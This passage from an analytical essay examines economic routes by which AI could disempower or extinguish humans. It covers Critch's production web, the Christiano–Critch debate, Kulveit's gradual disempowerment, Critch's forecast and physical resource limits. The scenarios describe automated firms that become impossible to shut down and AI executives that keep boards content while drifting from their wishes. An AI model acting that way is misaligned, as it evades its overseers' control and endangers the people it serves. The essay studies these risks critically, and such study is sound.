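Finally, ownership depends on courts and governments that uphold it. Thompson and colleagues worry that the shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, and the rules might then no longer protect smaller owners. Smith raises the possibility that AI systems might one day demand to own their means of production.

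Britain's landed families are a partial historical parallel. In the 1870s, a few thousand of them owned most of the country's land. Over the next few decades, cheap imported grain cut their rents, Parliament taxed their estates, and industrialists and ordinary voters took over much of their influence. Few of these families starved. Their decline supports Millidge's argument about disempowerment much better than it supports a prediction that owners would lose their livelihoods.

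### Taxes and public payments

Governments could pay people who have neither wages nor property. In the same example, a 2 per cent tax on income from compute would raise 594 units a day, almost twice total wages. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the income from it. An economy that rich could easily afford this, but the difficulty would be collecting the tax and keeping a government willing to pay.

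Many governments rely heavily on taxing work. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula from Korinek and Lockwood (2025) for the largest share of national income that a government can raise in this way:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly people cut their taxable work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40 per cent of income, the limit is about 46 per cent of national income. If capital receives 99 per cent, the limit is 1 per cent. Governments would therefore lose revenue just when more people needed help, unless they had found something else to tax.

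Irwin and colleagues propose to tax tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. At a rate of 10 per cent, an AI company would owe 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it sold to final users. The cloud companies that run the models would count the tokens and report the tax. If they could not check the count from outside the model, they would charge an amount based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the model. The money would go to the country where people used the AI, so poorer countries without AI companies would also get some.

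Such a tax could raise money early in the process, when people still buy most of what the economy produces. It would work less well later, because Irwin and colleagues exempt sales between businesses to avoid discouraging investment, and most sales in a machine economy would be exempt. They deliberately leave out a stage at which AI systems both produce and consume. They also have not yet solved the problem of people who run models on their own computers.

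Whether governments would go on paying is harder to predict. Irwin and colleagues compare the future with states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are funded mainly by oil rather than by their citizens' work and so have less reason to look after them. They claim that most people in these countries live in abject poverty. That is plainly untrue of Saudi citizens. Their government has long used oil money to provide them with public jobs, subsidies and free healthcare, though it gives them little say in government. Oil states are therefore better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would lose their livelihoods.

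Norway shows that oil wealth need not weaken citizens in that way. It was a stable democracy before it discovered oil, and it puts much of the revenue into a public fund. This supports Irwin and colleagues' advice to pass the necessary laws early, while governments still depend on workers. But oil companies cannot move an oilfield, whereas AI companies can shift their profits to low-tax countries. Every oil state has also still needed some of its people to work as soldiers and officials.

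### Jobs, wages and productivity in 2026

So far, the AI boom seems to have created more work in the United States than it has removed. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent. He estimates that construction and the accompanying rise in share prices have together raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. These estimates come from a single model, the one the Federal Reserve uses, and they exclude any gains in productivity, the signs of which Furman calls "debatable and not large". The effects come from spending prompted by AI, and most of them could disappear if share prices fell.

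In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find little disruption, describing the effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, but adoption was growing rapidly, and the economists finished most of their analysis in June.

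Opinions on productivity differ more widely. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the view that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as firms began to benefit from earlier investment in AI. In July, the Chinese business journalist Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), put the question to Furman and Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD. Furman thought that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. He expected annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent, not to the 10 per cent some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Mihov saw no AI miracle. He noted that hospitals need more radiologists now that AI helps them to read scans, as one would expect if machines still do only part of the job.

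Young workers may be an exception. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others found that employment among the youngest workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers. Irwin and colleagues cite the study as evidence that unemployment in exposed early-career jobs rose by 16 per cent, but it measured employment, and some of these workers may have found different jobs. General figures on hiring are hard to interpret too. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) notes that American job creation was close to zero over the previous year. But the labour force had hardly grown either, and unemployment was near its usual long-run level.

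Researchers' expectations provide only limited evidence. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies on well-being, nearly all from before 2025. Of the studies on income, 55 per cent expected mainly good effects, while 48 per cent of those on employment expected mainly bad ones. Over half of the 768 studies were conceptual, and only 28 per cent were quantitative.

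These data are reasonable evidence against the claim that AI had already taken away many livelihoods by late 2026. They are very weak evidence about full automation, because no economy has come near it. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise for a long time before they fall, so an economy heading for a wage collapse could look the same for years as one with a lasting supply of human work. A sharp fall in pay among people whose whole job AI could do more cheaply, and who had no better work elsewhere, would be more informative than the national averages, but even that might come slowly. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would remain worthwhile for decades to employ people for work that computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automating it halved every year.

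## How competing automated firms could drive humans out of the economy

People who had lost their wages could still influence production by spending income from shares or public payments. Anyone making the many-firms version of the byproduct argument therefore has to explain how people could lose this influence too. The usual explanation is that automated firms would come to trade mostly with one another. Human customers would matter less and less to these firms, which could eventually outbid people for the necessities of life.

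### Firms that need no human customers

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander described such an economy in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software, and each change raises profits. Later an automated investment fund buys the company, and the company's batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If every company changed in this way, the economy could go on building mines, railways and robot factories without serving any human purpose.

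Alexander's simplest case has two firms. One makes mining robots out of steel and the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. Suppose a robot takes 2 tonnes of steel to build and yields 3 tonnes before it wears out. If the firms reinvest everything, each generation has 50% more robots than the last, and after 20 generations there are more than 3,000 times as many. If a robot yields only 1.9 tonnes, production shrinks and eventually stops unless somebody outside the two firms pays to keep it going. Real firms would also need electricity, computer chips, spare parts and thousands of other goods. If any of these could be made only by people, the firms would have to keep buying from people.

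Alexander doubted that such loops would form. He argued that the first companies sold goods to people and later ones sold goods to those companies, and that nobody has a reason to finance a loop that serves no one, so it would have to arise by accident. He gave the small example of two pricing algorithms that drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. One seller's software set its price slightly below the other's, while the other's set its price about 27 per cent above the first's, so both prices climbed with every round. Nobody bought the book, and the price collapsed once somebody noticed.

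Alexander also thought that people would remain the "stockholders of last resort", because if one automated company owns another, there should be a human owner at the end of the chain. But he worried that supply chains could become very long, with perhaps a hundred companies between a mine and any human customer. If each company preserved 99 per cent of what the customer wanted, only 37 per cent would be left at the end, unless customers corrected the errors by refusing to buy. He added that a company told to maximise shareholder value might not keep its shareholders alive if other automated companies would invest in their place. He did not expect any of this to happen, because he thought superintelligence would emerge in a laboratory before anybody could build a whole economy around AI.

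In a 2020 research agenda known as ARCHES, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger described how such an economy could threaten human survival, a risk they call economic displacement (type 2b). They accept that an economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming would not in itself threaten survival. The threat would come if autonomous corporations spread from finance and supply chains into mining, oil and forestry, and some combination of them could sustain and expand itself without people. People would then have nothing the corporations needed, and so no power to bargain for humanity's survival.

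Critch and Krueger call such an economy "prepotent", meaning that it would transform the Earth at least as much as people have and that people could not stop it. They argue that its waste and resource use would endanger people by default, since people can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. The leading corporations could prevent this by agreeing to provide social assistance and environmental protection, but they would need a reason to do so that didn't depend on what people produce. Because no single team would have built the machine economy, nobody would be specifically responsible for making it safe.

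They discuss property only briefly, although people who owned land could still charge the corporations for using it. People would lose all their bargaining power only if they also lost their property or could no longer control how it was used.

### The production web

Critch told the fullest version of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with a new algorithm that combines language and planning. Competing technology companies use the algorithm to build management software that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff and even settle quarrels without them.

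Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so the management software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, and they begin to trade among themselves in materials, property, construction and utilities. New manufacturers join them, using robots that can build almost anything given materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. Together these firms form the production web, which can run without outside input. One firm in the web develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years nearly all the human workers have left, with generous retirement packages.

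At first people do very well, because the automated firms sell them a huge range of goods at low prices. But human-run banks are too slow for these firms, which switch to digital currencies and leave regulators no paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. Courts cannot help much, because under competition law they judge harm by its effect on consumers, who are getting cheap goods.

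Eventually everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the firms' sites are well defended and people depend on the firms for basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The firms no longer need to keep people content, and less and less of what they do benefits people. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need and machines do not, until no one can survive.

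In this scenario, people lose their jobs first, then their influence and finally their lives. They live comfortably for most of that time, and there is little poverty until the end. A government that tracked only incomes and prices would therefore see nothing wrong until it was too late to act.

The firms' goals are the least clear part of Critch's account. Critch writes that each firm's objective could loosely be described as maximising production in its industry, but that its real objective is a large, opaque set of parameters that developers tuned early on to produce good business results. The firms therefore acquire something like a production goal without anyone specifying it, because developers and customers keep choosing whatever produces most. Critch does not explain why firms tuned to run a business well would become willing to let their owners suffocate.

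### Why it may not matter who takes each step

In one of several versions of Critch's story, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and how this benefits society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen their rules too or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut down the web of firms, but the governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them.

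The fastest variant takes about two years. A fictional company releases a digital currency along with free bargaining software, which people use to set up organisations that run themselves. By day 150 these organisations have made deals with almost every major company. One of them builds free houses, 100,000 a day by the end of the first year, and others run news sites that publish flattering stories about the new economy. Armed drones visit some of the heads of state who have to approve nuclear disarmament. Three of the organisations then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day, so one would become 60 million in ten days if none ran out of materials. This variant requires much bolder assumptions about mining and energy than the others, and the drones make it partly a story about coercion.

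All the variants end the same way, which Critch attributes to an underlying pattern he calls a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend wanders off, the rest keep going and the stray catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different friends can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up.

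In the production web, competition keeps firms automating. Whichever firm automates a slow step gains customers, and its rivals must copy it or shrink. If one firm refuses, another takes its place, so shutting down or aligning a single firm changes little. An outsider could therefore predict that firms would eventually automate management without knowing which would do so first. Critch adds that it can be easier to persuade a whole group to skip a restaurant than to persuade one member to stay behind. Similarly, a rule that applied to every firm might be easier to sustain than one firm's restraint.

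The variants do not show that the outcome is robust, since Critch wrote all the endings. The evidence for robustness has to come from competition itself, which does not always push firms toward this outcome. Critch notes that companies have sometimes raced to improve their safety standards, and he supports a proposal for regulators to compete with one another to keep up with technology. One reader who greatly admired the post objected that a large part of the economy it describes always makes the most efficient change. Real firms with a strong position can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a company. Critch also assumes that every government eventually falls behind. He argues that how or when this happens doesn't matter, but premise 6 depends entirely on whether it happens at all.

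### Christiano's reply

In the comments on the post, Paul Christiano, who had led work on alignment at OpenAI, raised a more basic difficulty. A firm aligned with its shareholders would automate as fully as its rivals, trade in the same network and produce as efficiently, because that would make its shareholders richer. Competition can force firms to produce and invest a great deal, but it does not determine what their owners do with the proceeds. Christiano therefore asked at what point human interests would lose out.

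Suppose two firms have identical factories. One pays its profits to human shareholders on request, while the other always reinvests them. As long as the first firm's shareholders also choose to reinvest, nobody could tell the two apart. If oxygen became scarce, the first firm's AI would work as hard to secure it as other firms worked to secure steel. Its AI chief executive would also warn the board well in advance, since the disaster would be as bad for the firm as for the board.

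Christiano concluded that the systems in Critch's story must be badly misaligned, because they could do something much better for their owners, know this, and do not care. In his view, the scenario is dangerous only to the extent that individual AI systems are misaligned.

Another participant replied that loyalty to a company's share price differs from loyalty to its shareholders. A company can raise its share price while polluting the air its shareholders breathe. If somebody owns shares in two competing companies, one company can gain a little by ruining the other, which leaves that person poorer. This is a fair criticism of how companies behave now, and it means that an AI told to raise the share price would have an incomplete goal in the sense of premise 1. It does not rebut Christiano's argument, because his aligned firm pursues what its shareholders actually want.

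### How quickly do the biggest savers win?

A firm that spends money on people has less left to invest than one that reinvests everything, so its share of the economy might gradually shrink until it was negligible. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. In his example, most of the economy saves 99 per cent of its income and one person saves 95 per cent. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, that person's share would have fallen by about half.

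The calculation needs some assumptions. Suppose that everyone earns the same return on their wealth, that nobody pays tax, and that wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income its owner saves. If the economy as a whole saves a fraction S and grows by a factor G, the wealth of a person who saves a fraction s grows by a factor of

G^(s/S)

With s = 0.95, S = 0.99 and G = 10,000, this person's wealth grows about 6,900-fold, and their share of the economy falls by about 31 per cent. Their share would halve if they saved about 92 per cent. On these assumptions the effect is even weaker than Christiano supposed.

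A larger gap in saving changes the result. Christiano mentions that the world saves about 25 per cent of its income, while organisations that sought only power might save nearly all of theirs. If a person saves 25 per cent and the rest of the economy saves 100 per cent, 10,000-fold growth makes the person ten times richer but cuts their share of the economy to a thousandth of what it was. They lose nearly all their influence, and whether they can still live well depends on prices. They could buy ten times as much food as before if its price stayed the same, but could rent only a thousandth as much farmland if rents rose as fast as the economy.

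However, people would not need to spend a fixed fraction of their income to stay alive. Suppose a community owns assets worth 1,000, earns 20 per cent a year on them, and needs 10 a year to live well. It can set aside 50, which pays for its needs for ever, and reinvest all the income from the other 950. Its share of the economy then falls only once, by 5 per cent. If the cost of living rises by 15 per cent a year, the community must set aside 200. If the cost rises as fast as the return on its assets, no sum is enough. Whether people who care about human welfare can keep up therefore depends mainly on how quickly the cost of sparing people rises, which is largely a physical question.

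Christiano added that taxes usually move far more money from savers to spenders than these differences amount to. He thought competition was more likely to do harm through war between blocs or a race into space with insecure property rights, and that people and their AI systems should be working on treaties to prevent both.

### Boards that cannot slow down

Critch replied that the production web is a failure of bargaining. He imagines an AI chief executive that serves its board well and holds regular meetings to check that it is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement.

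Suppose two firms each make £10 million a year while both boards review their AI's decisions. If one board drops the reviews, its firm makes £12 million and its slower rival £4 million. If both drop them, unchecked mistakes reduce each firm's profit to £6 million. Each board does better by dropping the reviews whatever the other does, so both firms end up with £6 million instead of £10 million. An enforceable agreement to keep the reviews would solve this, but as Critch points out, competition law can make such agreements difficult.

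Critch also thinks of alignment as a matter of degree, and objected to treating it as something a system either has or lacks. He observes that multiplying 1 by itself a million times gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives almost zero. An economy of very slightly misaligned firms might therefore go badly wrong. But the multiplication applies only if the firms' errors compound and nobody corrects them.

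For the same reason, Critch said that giving everyone an AI system that served them faithfully would not automatically make society healthier. He compared this to turning up the volume on each person's ability to act. If everyone in a building turns up their own music, each person may get what they asked for and still be worse off.

Christiano disagreed, because he thought an AI that kept its board happy from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wanted was a textbook case of misalignment. A third participant suggested that the disagreement was about how much work the checks would take. If a small team could check a system in a couple of days, a board that skipped the check would have a slightly misaligned system, and better rules could solve the problem. If each check took a large part of the effort of training the system, the system was seriously misaligned to begin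 with.

Critch then gave an example in which two rival cultures both want to preserve human values, but a group that cares only about efficiency emerges inside one of them. The group makes that culture more productive, so the other culture allows a similar group to grow to keep up. By the time the leaders notice, the efficient groups are too powerful to control. Christiano asked why these groups would outcompete people who cared about human welfare and also invested for the future. Critch answered that groups with simple, shared values find it easier to cooperate, an idea Christiano had attributed to Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk.

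Christiano could not see how this applied to competing firms. He argued that if American manufacturers gave their best methods to Chinese rivals for nothing, they would lose business, and competition would drive them out of the market. He asked for a concrete example of the cooperation Critch had in mind. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. The discussion ended soon after without agreement, and Critch planned to address the main confusions in a new post.

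Christiano was more convincing on this point. Two firms with human owners could make the same deal as Critch's monopolies, so the example does not show that firms which ignore people have an advantage. Critch's point about the boards is stronger than that example, because it explains how people could knowingly accept worse and worse oversight. But worsening oversight leads to extinction only if the AI systems, once unsupervised, would let their owners die, and an AI that would do that is misaligned in the ordinary sense. Christiano's reply does not address the many people who own no shares, since a firm aligned with its shareholders protects its shareholders. Reliable alignment could save the owners and still leave everybody else dependent on the owners' goodwill or on the state.

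O'Neill and colleagues propose turning the main AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits with a social purpose, and encouraging cooperatives elsewhere. They would also replace maximising with "satisficing", meeting several needs at once without pushing any single objective to an extreme. By the savings calculation, a satisficing firm would lose market share but could survive. It would fail only if its costs rose above its rivals' prices, which could easily happen in an industry where larger factories have much lower costs per unit.

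### How the economy, the state and culture affect one another

Gradual disempowerment is a broader idea than the production web and does not require any firm or machine to have a production goal. Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that people are both the main workers and the main customers in today's economy. In the United States, wages make up about 60 per cent of national income, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for money, and because the customer has earned some too.

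Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep the economy serving human needs in two ways. People do this deliberately when they strike, boycott a company or buy according to their values. They also do it without trying, because firms need workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues think the second way matters more and is easy to overlook, since no economy has ever been without it. AI could weaken both, because people with lower wages would spend less and workers who were easy to replace would gain little by striking.

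Competition is only one of the pressures they describe. It takes years to train a human expert, but anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI system. Employers must pay minimum wages and payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but few such rules apply to AI. People also act on what they expect. If students think that AI will soon translate better than they can, fewer will train as translators, and firms will then turn to AI partly because translators have become scarce.

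In the worst case, absolute disempowerment, firms might outbid people for land and energy, as in the example of the tenant and the solar panels. They might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on, as a bus company drops a route when too few passengers pay to use it. Entertainment and other goods that need a lot of thought but few materials could stay cheap, even if people could not get enough food.

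Besides taxes, states need people to obey the law without constant force and to serve as soldiers and police. Even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues argue that an automated security force would remove this limit on state power, and that it might predict and prevent protests. Governments would have strong reasons to build one. It would save money and protect them against rival states, and it would not stage a coup as long as its controllers could keep it in check.

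Kulveit and colleagues also make a less familiar argument about culture. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems also create and spread ideas, a harmful one could outlast the people it harmed. Their early and mostly harmless example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 sometimes behaved as a moody character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

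Although these systems can keep one another in check, as when a government regulates an industry or voters replace a government, Kulveit and colleagues argue that their influence on one another can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. They also argue that fixing one system can put more strain on another. If a government paid everyone a basic income out of taxes on AI, it would no longer need its citizens' money and they would depend on it for income, so a measure that protects their livelihoods would also give the state more power over them.

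The strength of these effects matters a great deal. Suppose that automation directly costs people 10 per cent of their influence over the economy and 10 per cent of their influence over the state, and that each further point lost in one costs them k points in the other. The total loss in each is then

10 / (1 − k)

People lose 20 per cent if k is 0.5 and everything if it is 0.9. If the two systems hold each other in check, k is negative, and at −0.5 people lose less than 7 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that k could be positive, but they do not estimate it, and there are historical examples of both kinds. Workers in nineteenth-century Britain, for instance, had little economic power, yet they gained the vote and used it to improve their pay and conditions. However, employers and the army needed those workers, and full automation would remove that need.

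Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the economy AI controls, taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of important decisions. They expect such limits to delay the process at best. If only one country adopted them, it might fall behind, and the most powerful economies would then be those in which people had the least influence. They add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

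### Critch's forecast

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch gave a 35 per cent chance that people would lose control of one of the first AI systems with general human abilities and die out as a result. He gave a further 50 per cent chance that people would survive this stage but gradually hand the Earth over to AI, and die out through pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or a mixture of these. He calls this second route industrial dehumanization. He thought that extinction by this route would most likely become unavoidable between 2030 and 2040, and that the last people would die between 2040 and 2050.

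These figures imply that even if people kept control of the first such systems, they would have about a 77 per cent chance of dying out later (50 of the remaining 65 percentage points). Critch presents the figures as a personal forecast and does not derive them from a model. The forecast is far more pessimistic than anything the production web story or the bargaining argument could establish.

The forecast also relies on an attitude that was missing from the 2021 story. Critch expects 1 to 10 per cent of people to accept machines replacing humanity, a view he calls successionism, and to gain power as the economy automates. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he guesses that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, already feel this way. Aligning AI systems with their users would not help, because the systems might serve people who did not mind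 if humanity died out. The forecast therefore differs somewhat from the original byproduct argument, since some of the people responsible would knowingly accept the outcome.

Critch proposes strengthening industries that serve people and have no use for machines as customers, such as healthcare, farming and education. Companies in these industries would have a commercial interest in keeping people alive and could lobby for laws that did so. His own company helps patients collect their medical records and prepare for appointments. One reader asked how people could keep such laws in place once they had no economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they could not, and that to avoid extinction people must, almost by definition, keep some power over machines. Another reader thought the balance between industries was too abstract to base a plan on.

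Readers also questioned whether extinction would happen this way. One pointed out that technology advanced enough to replace the whole human economy would probably offer much quicker ways to kill everyone, by accident or on purpose. Slow industrial decline would then rarely be the cause of extinction, even if people kept control of their AI systems. Critch agreed that any extinction completed within the next decade would probably result from loss of control, but he was also forecasting deaths as late as 2050.

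Another reader noted that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. They would only need to be persuaded that extinction was coming and that a particular policy would prevent it. Advanced AI might help them agree on both points, and if the decline took many years, they would have time to use it.

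## What production could do to land, water, air and climate, and what sparing people would cost

In Critch's production web, automated firms eventually kill people by using up arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. Supplies of all three are very large, so how soon industry could exhaust them depends mostly on how fast it grows. The estimates below use growth rates of 3 per cent a year, roughly the world economy's current rate, and 30 per cent, which economists often call explosive growth. They assume that industry's use of each resource grows as fast as industrial output, which probably overstates the danger because firms tend to learn to make more from less.

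### Land, water and oxygen

The world has about 14 million square kilometres of arable land, and building takes little of it each year. Christopher Bren d'Amour and colleagues estimated in 2017 that growing cities would cover about 2 per cent of the world's cropland between 2000 and 2030. A machine economy might use far more for solar panels. Averaged over day, night and the seasons, a solar farm yields about 10 watts per square metre, so panels on all the arable land would supply about 140 terawatts. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of roughly 20 terawatts. If the whole economy ran on panels laid on farmland, it would need all of that land after growing sevenfold. That would take about 66 years at 3 per cent growth a year and about seven years at 30 per cent.

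Firms would have little reason to start with farmland, though. The Sahara is sunnier and nearly empty, and panels there could supply at least 90 terawatts. Firms would seek farmland early only where it was flat, cheap and close to factories and power lines. Solar developers sometimes choose farmland today for the same reasons.

Fresh water renews itself, so the relevant limit is the yearly flow. People can reach about 12,500 cubic kilometres a year and withdraw about 4,000, most of it for farms and about 750 for industry. Industry would have to grow 17-fold to need the whole flow, which would take 95 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one. But factories and power stations return much of the water they take, often warm or dirty, so pollution could spoil a river long before industry drained it.

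Thirst is the least likely way that maximising production would kill people. The world's population drinks about 9 cubic kilometres of water a year. Desalinating that much seawater would take less than 4 gigawatts, about the output of four large nuclear reactors. Replacing all the water that farms use would take about 1.1 terawatts, or 6 per cent of the world's present energy supply. If industry took the rivers, people would therefore go hungry unless somebody was willing to use that much energy to water their crops.

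Oxygen would last much longer than either. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes, and burning fuel uses about 40 billion tonnes a year, so the supply would last 30,000 years at the present rate. People live permanently in a Peruvian mining town 5,100 metres up, where each breath contains little more than half the oxygen it would at sea level. Halving the supply would therefore bring most of the world near the limit of what people can endure. The supply would halve in about 206 years if use grew by 3 per cent a year, and in about 32 years if it grew by 30 per cent.

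Even these figures are too pessimistic, because the fuel would run out. The geochemist Wallace Broecker calculated in 1970 that burning all known reserves of fossil fuel would use less than 3 per cent of the oxygen in the atmosphere. For someone living on the coast, losing that much would be like moving to a town 250 metres above sea level. The carbon dioxide released would do far more harm. A system could remove oxygen deliberately, perhaps to stop its machines from rusting, but oxygen is the weakest part of Critch's ending because ordinary industrial growth would not suffocate anybody.

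### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat, whatever its source. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, so it warms until it radiates as much as it receives. Nachtrieb and Smith, whose work DSHR's Blog (2026) summarises, call the resulting limit on growth the Kelvin Limit and point out that it would apply even if energy were unlimited.

The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Human energy use would reach 1 per cent of that, or 1,200 terawatts, after growing 60-fold from 20. At a growth rate g, this takes

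ln 60 / ln(1 + g)

years, which is about 139 years at 3 per cent and 16 at 30 per cent. At 18 per cent, the rate in Korinek and Suh's simulations, it takes 25 years. Energy supply actually grew by 1.7 per cent in 2025, and at that rate it would take more than 240.

| Limit | Growth needed | Years at 3% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels cover all arable land | 7-fold | 66 | 7 |
| Industry needs all accessible fresh water | 17-fold | 95 | 11 |
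| Waste heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight | 60-fold | 139 | 16 |
| Burning fuel halves atmospheric oxygen | over 400-fold | 206 | 32 |

The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so in a simple model, waste heat equal to a fraction f of absorbed sunlight multiplies the Earth's surface temperature of about 288 kelvin by (1 + f)^(1/4). The planet warms by about 0.7 °C when waste heat reaches 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, and by about 7 °C at 10 per cent. Growth from 1 to 10 per cent takes another 78 years at the slower rate, or nine at the faster one.

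This model leaves out feedbacks that increase the warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. If waste heat has the same effect as an equal amount of heating from carbon dioxide, these feedbacks raise the first figure from 0.7 to about 1.8 °C. The model also leaves out greenhouse gases, whose heating effect is now about 70 times that of waste heat. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* puts fossil fuels at 86 per cent of primary energy in 2025. If industry grew 60-fold with the same energy mix, its emissions would wreck the climate long before its waste heat had much effect.

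Other omitted factors could reduce or delay the warming. Solar panels and wind turbines mostly use energy that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, so they add little heat. An economy that ran on them would run short of land first, since panels on all the world's ice-free land would supply only about 1,300 terawatts. Nuclear fission or fusion would need little land but would add all its heat to the planet. The oceans would delay the warming by decades. A government, or a system that cared about people, could also cancel 1,200 terawatts of heat by raising the share of sunlight the Earth reflects from 30 to 30.7 per cent.

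Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in 2010 that warming of about 7 °C would begin to make some regions too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors, and that 11 or 12 °C would extend these conditions to most places where people now live. People could still live near the poles or in cooled buildings, so killing everyone would take more heat, or the loss of food and power as well. Machines would tolerate the heat much better, since computer chips routinely run at 70 or 80 °C. A system that valued only output would therefore have little reason to limit warming to a level that suited people.

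Published estimates of when growth would reach the heat limit differ mainly because they use different growth rates. The astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam find in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) that an Earth-like planet could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by around 1 per cent a year. The economist Naudé expects in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026) that growth will reach a thermodynamic limit in less than 400 years, or about 26 years after somebody invents a superintelligence.

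Growth could be faster than 30 per cent if robots built more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *The industrial explosion* that the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. They tentatively estimate that it would double in about a year with present-day physical technology and plentiful AI to direct the work. If robots and their factories began with a thousandth of the world's energy use, and their use doubled every year, it would reach 1,200 terawatts in 16 years. This calculation ignores shortages of materials, which would probably slow the growth. The number of robots last doubled over six years, and people built nearly all of them.

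### What data centres use now

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The report projects that they will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 per cent of world electricity demand. Their 2025 use averaged 55 gigawatts, or 0.3 per cent of the world's energy supply, and would have to grow about 22,000-fold to reach 1,200 terawatts.

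However, the agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports a 17 per cent rise that year, compared with 3 per cent for all electricity. At 17 per cent a year, data centres would reach the heat limit of 1,200 terawatts in about 64 years, though few industries have grown that fast for so long. Nachtrieb and Smith project that AI will use as much electricity as the rest of the world combined by about 2050. Based on the agency's figures for 2030, that would be about 3.5 terawatts, still only 0.3 per cent of the heat limit.

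Data centres' water use is similarly small by global standards. In 2025 the agency estimated that they consume about 560 billion litres a year, including the water that power stations use to supply them with electricity. This is about one part in 22,000 of the accessible flow.

The land that data centres use is harder to measure. Meta planned its Hyperion campus in Louisiana for a site of about 9 square kilometres, and the campus could eventually use 5 gigawatts. If the world's data centres took up four times as much land per gigawatt, they would cover about 400 square kilometres, the size of a small English county. Running them entirely on solar power would take about another 5,500 square kilometres, or 0.04 per cent of the world's arable land.

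Local use can be large even when the global total is small. Data centres used 22 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, enough to affect what other customers pay and whether they can get a connection. These figures are a reason to watch local prices and permits, but they provide very little evidence about premise 4, because data centres are only one part of the economy in that scenario, which also includes mines, power stations and factories that build one another.

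### The price of Earth's sunlight

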